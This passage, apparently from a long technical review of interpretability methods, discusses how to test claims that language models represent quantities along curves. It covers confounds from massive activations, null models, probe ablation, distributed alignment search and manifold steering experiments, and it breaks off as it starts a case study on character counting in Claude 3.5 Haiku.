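Language models often produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, especially the first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) cites values a thousand to a million times larger than usual. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance among individual activations on the first principal component (PC1) in the middle layers of the models they studied.

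Averaging doesn't remove the problem. If one in ten inputs at depth 0 had an extra 100 units along one coordinate, the centroid for depth 0 would move by 10 units, enough to produce the outlier in the example above. The value 0 is especially likely to be affected, since depth 0, row 0 and indentation 0 tend to come at the start of a text.

Massive activations could explain another of Bassi and Tomar's results. PC1's share for table rows and indentation jumps abruptly to nearly 100% in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, but not in the Gemma models. They attribute this difference to architecture. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations are much more dominant in a related model, Qwen-2.5-7B, than in the Gemma models. They didn't test Qwen3-4B, so the explanation is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by plotting the length of each activation.

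Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so it's safer to look for activations with large norms at every position.

Comparing PC1 with the length of the activation also helps. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports a layer where PC1 held 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. When all vectors were rescaled to length 1, PC1's share fell to 26.1%. Rescaling would merge values that really do lie along a ray from the origin, so a careful analyst reports results with and without it.

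Any score weighted by variance has the same weakness. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder that reproduced 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the fraction of variance missed outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w) times the fraction missed overall. Here that factor was about 890.

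### Averages can draw lines and curves

Centroids can form a perfect line even when the network has no intermediate states. Suppose it has only two, L for "low" and H for "high", and an input with value v produces H with probability p(v). The centroid is then

c(v) = (1 − p(v))·L + p(v)·H

If p rises with v, the centroids lie in order on a straight line from L to H, even though every individual activation is at either L or H. Now suppose there are three states, L, M and H, that don't lie on a line, and their probabilities are (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t² as t runs from 0 to 1. The centroids then trace an arc of a parabola, although no activation lies on it between the ends.

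We can detect the mixture by projecting the individual activations onto the line. If the line is real, the activations for an intermediate value should form a single peak in the middle, whereas a mixture forms one peak at each end. In the two-state case, the standard deviation at the halfway value is half the length of the line. In Bassi and Tomar's data, the weak bracket probes suggest that activations for different depths overlap a good deal.

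Uneven sample sizes make some centroids noisier than others. The expected squared error of a centroid is S²/n, where S² is the total variance of the activations around it and n is the number of inputs. For the same S², a depth with 20 inputs has ten times the expected squared error of a depth with 200. Rare values often lie at the end of the range, where random errors can look like a bend or an outlier. Using the same number of inputs for every value makes the errors comparable, and splitting the inputs in half shows whether a bend appears in both halves.

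### Things that change along with the variable

Bassi and Tomar label each number with its order of magnitude, the whole part of log₁₀ of the value. For whole numbers, this is the number of digits minus one, so 1,000 gets the same label as 9,999 but a different one from 999. A probe could therefore score well from the number of digits alone, without any information about size within an order of magnitude.

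The labels could also hide a real curve. Four-digit numbers in web text are often years, while two-digit numbers may be ages, prices or sports results. The centroids would reflect topic as well as numerical size, and the effect of topic could easily be larger. So the lack of a curve in this dataset is weak evidence that the models have no curve for numbers.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tries to separate size from digit count. It uses partial R², which is the share of the remaining variance that one predictor explains after another has explained all it can:

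partial R² = (R² with both − R² with the other alone) / (1 − R² with the other alone)

The logarithm of the number had a partial R² of 55–63%, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. Nouns matched to the numbers for word frequency showed no similar gradient, so frequency probably doesn't explain the gradient either. But equal amounts in different units had less similar representations than different amounts in the same unit, so the wording also affects these distances.

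Frequency needs a separate check because it doesn't rise or fall evenly with a number's size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) points out that round numbers are disproportionately common in language, so a bump at 10 or 100 may reflect how often the number appeared in the model's training data.

Text position is a likely confound for row number in tables, since row 14 always comes later than row 0. The fifth row comes much later in a nine-column table than in a three-column one, so using tables of different widths lets one compare the same row at different positions, or different rows at the same position.

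Differences in vocabulary between prompts can be mistaken for a representation of the quantity being studied. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares short-term and long-term choices. When the prompts stated the time spans, PCA separated the two groups, which the paper attributes to differences in surface vocabulary. When the time spans were only implied, PCA found no separation, but a probe still reached 99.2% accuracy. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, and the paper concludes that the signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept". The shuffled-label test doesn't justify that conclusion, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to vocabulary as well as their link to time. Probes trained on the correct labels already scored around 80% or better at layer 0, where little processing has taken place, so vocabulary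 may well contribute to their accuracy.

A stronger design puts the same values into different contexts. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) presents the numbers 1 to 9 as digits and as words, in sentences about comparison, the next or previous number, and properties such as being even. It also inserts each number at random into unrelated seven-word pieces of Wikipedia text, 100 times per number. A shape fitted in one context should still fit in the others if it reflects the number rather than the template.

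### Null models, from easy to strict

A null model needs to keep the features that could produce a misleading result and remove the structure that the researcher claims to have found. These four null models are in rough order of strictness.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a result shows if it beats the null |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The labels are related to the activations |
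| Random vectors | The number of values and dimensions | High dimension alone doesn't explain the shape |
| Random smooth curves | How quickly similarity falls off between values | Smoothness alone doesn't explain the shape |
| Matched noise | The measured size, and ideally the smoothness, of everything outside the claimed structure | The extra structure isn't noise |

Shuffling labels between values is a good way to test order, but it doesn't change the share of variance on PC1 or the participation ratio.

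Random directions are often too weak a control. When Bassi and Tomar replaced Gemma-2-2B's activations along the top three centroid directions with those from another input, probe accuracy for indentation fell from 0.93 to 0.43. Doing the same along three random directions had no noticeable effect. But the activations have 2,304 dimensions, so three random directions hold only about 0.13% of the variance on average. A fairer control would use directions that hold as much variance as the top three but are unrelated to indentation.

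### Striking geometry from arbitrary words

A dispute about categories shows how misleading random vectors can be. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that Gemma and Llama-3 models use to score each possible next token. They reported that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a generalisation of a triangle. They also reported that the vector for a general concept, such as animal, is perpendicular to the step from it to a more specific one, such as mammal.

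*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis on five invented categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated words, and found much the same corners and right angles. The fuller version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, found these shapes even after replacing the model's vectors with random ones.

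Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 for the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions. The analysis begins with whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. This pushes the vectors even closer to perpendicular.

Nested word lists then supply the right angles between general and specific concepts. Take three perpendicular word vectors a, b and c of length 1, and represent a category by its mean, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then

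m·(a − m) = m·a − m·m = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The mean is exactly perpendicular to the step from the category to its member, whatever the three words are.

One of the criticised paper's authors agreed in the comments that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. Pairing concepts with random parents did not produce right angles, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation. Shuffling the word vectors did produce them, as expected from the calculation above. But when the researchers estimated the general and the specific concept from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors and remained for the real ones.

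This answers the objection about right angles fairly well. The reply also says that the contribution was a way to give concept vectors a length, and that the polytopes follow from this. The plots alone therefore remain weak evidence of learned structure. More recently, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) concluded that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. It argues that word co-occurrence makes successive principal components split a taxonomy from coarse to fine.

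Whitening is even riskier for ordered values. If the centroids of the twelve months span eleven dimensions, whitening them with their own covariance always makes them equally far apart. January is then as close to July as to February, even if the months formed a clean circle before whitening.

### Random smooth curves

Independent random vectors are too easy a null to reject for ordered values, because neighbouring values of most real quantities have similar representations. Suppose instead that twelve values arranged in a loop have random vectors in thousands of dimensions, with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, 0.49 between vectors two steps apart, and so on around the shorter side. The first two principal components then form a circle in the right order and hold 59% of the variance, by the wave formula from the previous section. The next pair holds 16%.

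A ring of months therefore shows that neighbouring months are similar, which is a real finding if shuffled labels don't reproduce it. It isn't evidence that the model has built a circle for any further purpose. Showing that would require a feature in the data that smoothness doesn't predict. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) makes this kind of argument about a network trained on nuclear physics, whose embeddings of proton numbers separate even from odd, whereas smoothness would put neighbouring numbers together.

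Independent evidence can help too. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) finds turning points in a PCA plot of how models change during training. It interprets them only because the models' errors on unfamiliar inputs follow the same trend.

Randomising phases is one way to generate smooth null data. *Learning in brain-computer interface control* (2019), a neuroscience study, splits each recorded signal into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds the waves back together. For activations, each signal would be the values of one coordinate as the variable runs through its range. The study uses the same shifts for every channel, which preserves the correlations between channels. Shared shifts would not work for testing whether months form a circle, because they only rotate the circle. Using separate shifts for each coordinate gives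 random smooth loops instead.

The method also treats the last value as a neighbour of the first. For years or counts, which don't wrap around, it's better to generate random open curves whose similarity falls off at the measured rate.

### Matched noise and the curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found that a single block of 16 dimensions, learned by a dictionary that groups directions together, covers all the orientations. They showed the network synthetic curves at 1,800 orientations and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic completes one turn as the curve rotates through 360 degrees, the second completes two, and so on. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180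 degrees, which would explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond to both.

Harmonics can describe any response on a circle, including noise, so finding some variance in the second and third is weak evidence of a real layout. Fel and colleagues therefore kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest, which made up 56% of the input's variance, with random noise of equal energy. They passed the result through the same block and repeated the analysis 200 times. Noise spread evenly over 900 frequencies should put only about 0.06% of the variance on each.

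The last row of the table was added for comparison and is calculated from the wave formula. It describes a random smooth loop in which the correlation falls to 0.7 over 30 degrees, as in the months example.

| Share of variance (%) | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's response | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic with matched noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
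| Random smooth loop | 56 | 15 | 9 | 4 |

The second and third harmonics are each more than 300 times the noise null. The block didn't create them either, because it left an input containing only the first harmonic unchanged, and the network's raw response has even more variance in the higher harmonics. Fel and colleagues can safely conclude that the harmonics come from the network.

The noise in the null has the right size but isn't smooth, because its values at neighbouring orientations are unrelated. A random smooth loop comes close to the real shares without giving the second or third harmonic any special role. The harmonics are therefore real, but they may be only the ones that any smooth closed curve has. A stricter null would use noise as smooth as the network's response.

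### Does the vocabulary form a smooth shape at all?

Calling a layout a manifold implies that it's smooth and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this for token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r. On a smooth k-dimensional shape, this count grows roughly in proportion to rᵏ, so a plot of its logarithm against log r has a slope of about k.

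A change in the slope that is significant at the 0.001 level rejects the hypothesis of a smooth manifold around that token. The more permissive null hypothesis, a fibre bundle, allows the shape to have more dimensions at short distances than at long ones, so only an increase in the slope rejects it.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle (short / long distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
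| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. A single genuine exception would rule out a smooth manifold for the entire vocabulary, but a sharply curved manifold could produce the same rejections, because the test assumes a limit on how tightly the manifold bends. Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting a sample of plots. Failure to reject the hypothesis at the other tokens isn't evidence for a manifold. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a later view that the representations consist of several smooth pieces, possibly with different numbers of dimensions.

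None of this rules out a curve for a single variable. The years from 1900 to 1999 could lie on a smooth curve even if the token embeddings have sharp points and junctions elsewhere. The test covers only the input embeddings, whereas most reported curves come from activations in later layers, often averaged over many contexts. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings can carry through to a model's output, but that result also concerns the token space as a whole.

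The result matters more for methods that assume smoothness across all tokens. If path lengths are estimated from nearest neighbours, for example, a route between two years might pass through unrelated words. Restricting the analysis to the variable's own values avoids this, but leaves too few points to run the same test. With only twelve months, we can't measure how the number of points grows with distance.

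## How does one test whether the model uses the layout?

A curve that beats every null model may still have no influence on the model's output. To test for influence, researchers change the activation and check whether the answer changes. They can remove the subspace that holds the values (ablation), swap in the corresponding part of another activation (patching), or move the activation to the position of a chosen value (a form of steering). Removal can show only that something in the subspace matters. Swapping is a more specific test because researchers can predict what the new answer should be. By moving the activation, they can also test positions between the values.

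### Removing, swapping and moving

With P as the projection onto the subspace, removal gives h′ = h − Ph and a swap gives h′ = h − Ph + Ph_source. A move works like a swap, except that the new part comes from c, the point that a fitted curve assigns to the chosen value:

h′ = h − Ph + Pc

When the subspace is a single direction v of length 1, the swap becomes

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

The table shows them applied to the half circle of five values, with 2 at (−0.71, 0.71) as the starting point and 5 at (1, 0) as the target.

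| Intervention | New position | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the horizontal direction | (0, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Swap the horizontal direction with that of 5 | (1, 0.71) | 1.22 |
| Swap both directions with those of 5 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Move halfway to 5 in a straight line | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.38 |
| Move halfway to 5 along the arc | (0.38, 0.92) | 1 |

All natural activations in this example are at distance 1, so three of the five interventions create an activation that the network never produces. If the output then goes wrong, the cause may be the loss of the variable or just the activation's unusual position.

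### Predicting the answer after a swap

A swap is most informative when it should produce an answer that is correct for neither prompt. For example, the answers to "What day is four days after Monday?" and "What day is two days after Thursday?" are Friday and Saturday. If a subspace holds the starting day, replacing its contents in the first prompt with those from the second should make the model give the day four days after Thursday, which is Monday. An answer of Saturday would suggest that the swap had carried over the second prompt's answer instead of its starting day.

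Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer predicted by a hypothesised algorithm, here "take the starting day and add the number". A perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect on the network as on the algorithm (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

Comparing scores for subspaces of different sizes can show how much of a curve the network uses. Suppose a network identifies each of the five values on the half circle by the nearest centroid, and we swap only the horizontal coordinate. Of the 20 possible swaps between different values, 8 give the right answer and 10 the wrong one. The other 2 land at the centre, equally far from every value. For example, swapping from 5 into 3 gives (1, 1), which is closest to 4. A network that uses only the horizontal coordinate would get all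 20 right. Swapping both coordinates gives a perfect score for either network, so that result doesn't show that the network uses the height.

### Learning the subspace from behaviour

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for the subspace that best transfers a variable from one input to another. It works as follows:

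1. Rotate the activations of both inputs with a learned matrix.
2. Swap the first k coordinates, then rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the predicted answer.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

DAS looks for an effect on the output, unlike PCA or a probe. The original method requires the experimenter to choose k, the number of dimensions to swap. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k as well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version of DAS, in which an invertible map gives each variable its own subspace and puts everything irrelevant to behaviour in another.

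A subspace can score highly and still contain information other than the variable being tested. The original DAS experiments found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But the entailment subspace could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the words. The intervention could have transferred those identities, leaving the network to work out the entailment afterwards.

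The DAS score doesn't show the shape of the layout either. A swap copies in a position the model produced on another input, so it works for any arrangement of the values, including one where every weekday has its own axis. One way to make DAS sensitive to the layout would be to train the rotation without Wednesdays and test it on Wednesday. If the days lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, swapping that subspace should still transfer Wednesday, but if each day has its own axis, nothing in training would have led the learned subspace to include Wednesday's.

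### When a swap opens a dormant path

Optimising for an effect on the output can produce an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third transmits the input to the output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has no component along the third unit. If we run the model on an input of 1 but replace the hidden units' component along v with its value for an input of 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

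The swap transfers the input perfectly without changing the unit that carries it. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit produces the effect. An orderly curve in the swapped subspace could therefore lie entirely in directions that the network ignores.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving a bottle of milk to someone, the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction for this information in the hidden units of an MLP layer, which processes each token position separately. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no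 effect on anything later.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the gap between the two names' scores. A reduction of 100% makes the names equally likely.

| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
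| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer, and most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the same check. Makelov and colleagues conclude that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

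Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object to the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also point out that intervening on the learned MLP direction flips only about 4% of answers, which they would report as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three effects of this size would together change the answer.

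Wu and colleagues also argue that the check can reject a clearly correct direction. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the unit that carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using this shorter vector in the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. However, the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector gives the full 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling, so the check can't separate the two directions in this network. They differ in that swapping along the misleading direction sets the second unit to 2, a value it never takes naturally.

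The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They also rightly recommend fitting the direction on many examples and testing it on others. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which could yield a direction that merely produces the second fact's answer.

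### Removal that leaves the variable in place

Removal has the opposite problem, because the variable may survive it. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then after removal

w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0

for every input. The original probe must fail, whatever the model does. The collapse in probe accuracy that Bassi and Tomar saw after patching is likewise a fact about the probe, not about the model's answers.

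In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained new probes on the activations after removal. The main experiments used small transformers and recurrent networks that tracked bracket depth, the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd number of ones), or the result of a series of permutations. In the first layer of a transformer trained on bracket depth, the new probe was 100% accurate, like the old one, although the removal had reduced the model's own accuracy by almost a third.

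Jiang explains this with an activation (y, y) that holds two copies of the same variable. Removing the first copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy, and the removal has no effect if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model can work without y, because the second copy is still there.

In a stricter test, experimenters remove one probe direction, fit a new probe, remove its direction, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance or they reach a limit. They then remove all these directions at once from the running model. This table shows the results for some of Jiang's networks, which have 128 dimensions. Each loss is given as a share of the accuracy above chance.

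| Variable and network | Directions removed | Loss from probe directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 66 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

For parity, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that the models didn't need the information.

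The last row shows why the control must have the same number of dimensions as the subspace under test. For bracket depth, removing 100 random directions out of 128 does serious damage, although removing 96 barely affects the parity transformer. A control with only a few random directions is too weak because it holds so little variance. Jiang therefore also removed random directions that held nearly as much variance as the probe's direction. The models lost at most 0.4% of their accuracy, so variance alone doesn't explain the damage from removing the probe's direction. In a pretrained model, some probe directions held no more variance than a random direction, and Jiang treats the lack of damage from removing them as uninformative.

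Even the stricter test covers only linear information. On the half circle, for example, the height still separates 3 from 1 and 5 after the horizontal direction is removed. In one recurrent network, removing 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, yet the network still solved the task.

Probes are also a poor guide to where to intervene. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open-weight language model, on bracket depth. The probe did best at layer 11, but removing its direction lowered accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points.

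### Two curves and the paths between them

Removing and swapping can show that a subspace matters, but testing the curve itself requires moving activations along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough comparison of curved and straight paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?", and recorded the residual stream for the last token at layer 28 of 32.

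They fitted one curve to the activations and another to the outputs. For the activation curve, they kept the top 64 principal components, averaged all activations with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) exactly through these centroids. For the behaviour curve, they averaged the model's probabilities for the possible answers, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability, which makes ordinary straight-line distance a sensible measure of the difference between two distributions p and q:

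d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

They then drew a second smooth curve through these points.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the activation curve with the behaviour curve in two ways. First, without intervening on the model, they measured the distance between pairs of points along each curve and correlated the two sets of distances. Second, they steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the output was from the nearest point on the behaviour curve at each step.

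For the third comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce the outputs along it, starting from a straight line. They then calculated an R² for how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the behaviour curve: | | | | |
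| distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the behaviour curve: | | | | |
| steering along the activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² with the activation curve: | | | | |
| path found from the outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
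| straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve moved the model's answer smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. This is unsurprising because, if the days lie on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, which is equally far from all seven days.

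The correlations are the weakest part of the evidence, at least for letters and ages, because Wurgaft and colleagues drew those curves through the centroids in the known order. If each letter had its own axis, with no orderly arrangement, a curve through the centroids in alphabetical order would still have steps of about equal length, so the distance along it between two letters would grow with the number of letters between them. The same would happen on the behaviour curve, and the correlation would be close to 1. For weekdays and months, the order came from the angles of the centroids in the top two principal components, so the correlations could more easily have been low.

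The backwards search is more convincing because it uses only the outputs. The probabilities for the seven weekdays and the extra entry sum to one, so only seven can vary freely. The search could vary 32 coordinates, so many different paths might have produced the right outputs. The paths it found bent towards the activation curve, although the R² for ages was only 0.47, so those paths could still differ considerably from the curve. For every task except weekdays, a small penalty also discouraged activations with unusually large or small norms, which would have kept the search closer to natural activations.

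The steering comparison has a confound. Steering along the curve changed only the top 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages. Some of the extra deviation under straight steering could come from losing the other components. A fairer comparison would change only the same 64 components in both cases.

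### Positions on a hill and words on a grid

The largest gap between curved and straight distances comes from a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the current frame and the driver's action. Its image encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and they fitted a curve through the average activations for successive positions of the car.

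Across 1,225 pairs of positions, distance along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distance along the behaviour curve. Straight-line distance correlated at only 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so positions at opposite ends of the track can have similar activations. It must be quite tangled, since evenly spaced positions around a single circle would still give about 0.63.

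The 0.99 is partly built in, however. "Behaviour" in this task doesn't mean the predicted frames. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the probability of each position b from the distance between the activation v and the point μ_b on the activation curve:

p(b) ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5)

The behaviour curve is therefore a transformed version of the activation curve, and distances along the two curves would be closely related even if the rest of the model did not use the activation curve. The frames are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight path, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

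They also tested a two-dimensional layout. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the language model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The words have no such arrangement in ordinary text, so the model had to learn the layout from its prompt. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could steer the model along either axis of the grid while keeping its position on the other almost unchanged.

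### Moving the mean of a distribution

A curved path can also change one property of the output while preserving another. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over numbers. After about 100 samples, this distribution closely matched the one the numbers came from.

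Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700, kept the standard deviation at 100, and found that the activations lay on a curve. They then steered the activations from the centroid for 300 towards the centroid for 700. When they steered in a straight line, the predicted distribution widened so much along the way that, at a mean of 500, it no longer resembled the one the model would produce for that mean. Steering along the curve moved the mean but kept the standard deviation close to 100.

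How much the distribution widens depends on how the later layers treat a point between two activations. If the halfway point produced an equal mixture of the two distributions, the standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. If it produced an average of their log probabilities instead, the result would be a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A straight path doesn't have to widen the distribution, so the result of the experiment is informative about this model.

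Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with the directions of linear probes trained to recognise particular means. Adding a single fixed direction distorted the output again. Changing the direction gradually as the mean changed worked better, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### What better steering along a curve proves

These experiments show that natural activations follow a curve and that the model's output changes smoothly along it. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the curve in its computation.

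The way the path is built guarantees part of the success. The weekday curve passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which are averages of activations from prompts with those answers. Putting the Tuesday average into a late layer should make the model answer "Tuesday" whatever the layout. A useful control would follow straight segments from each centroid to the next. On the half circle, these segments stay at least 92% of the radius away from the centre. If this path worked as well as the smooth curve, the experiment would be evidence for the order of the centroids but not for the curve's shape between them.

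The main alternative explanation is that steering along the curve works because it keeps activations in the range that real inputs produce. Training shapes the later layers to handle those activations, and their response to others may be erratic. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites work finding that steering vectors move the residual stream to points that almost surely no prompt produces. On this account, straight steering fails because it leaves the range of real inputs, even if the model reads the variable along a straight direction. Wurgaft and colleagues' theory is close to this. It treats steering along the curve as following the shortest path, with distances defined to be small where natural activations are common and large elsewhere.

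The half circle shows how the comparison can mislead. Suppose a network rescales each activation to length 1, as many models roughly do, and then reads only the horizontal coordinate. Along the arc, the reading changes smoothly from 1 to 5. Along the straight line between the arc's ends, rescaling moves every point left of the centre to 1 and every point right of it to 5, so the reading jumps. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern, but here the height matters only because it keeps the length constant. If we replaced the height with an equally large component in an unrelated direction, the reading would still change smoothly.

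This suggests a sharper control for real models, which is to move the activation off the curve while keeping its length and other general statistics normal. If the output still changes smoothly, that particular curve wasn't needed. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from the data without labels, but this doesn't show whether the curve is needed, because the paper still compares steering paths by how natural their outputs look.

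The choice of layer also affects what an intervention shows. At layer 28 and the last token, Llama has mostly finished adding four days to Monday, so Wurgaft and colleagues were mainly moving its answer. The same results could appear in a model that compares numbers along one direction, or one that does calendar sums without using a visible circle. They acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and leave intermediate quantities to future work. For the weekday task, testing an intermediate quantity would mean moving the starting day along its curve at an earlier layer and checking whether the answer moves by the same number of days.

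## How does a language model count characters along a curve?

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public, tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. The model represents this intermediate quantity along a curve, and its answer changed when the researchers moved the count along that curve. They also traced how the model computes the count and how later layers use it, which makes this the fullest case of a curve that researchers have both measured and shown that a model uses.

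### When to break a line

Emails, source code and scanned court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends. This text has a limit of 50 characters:

| Characters | Line |
|---|---|
| 49 | After gallium was ruled out due to melting point, |
| 47 | the engineers on the project chose the chemical |
| 42 so far | element with atomic number 13, also called |

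The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, including the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would end at character 46 and fit. The model has to work out the current character count, the line width and the length of the next word. The width is slightly uncertain because the two finished lines would look the same at any limit from 49 to 52. Claude gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

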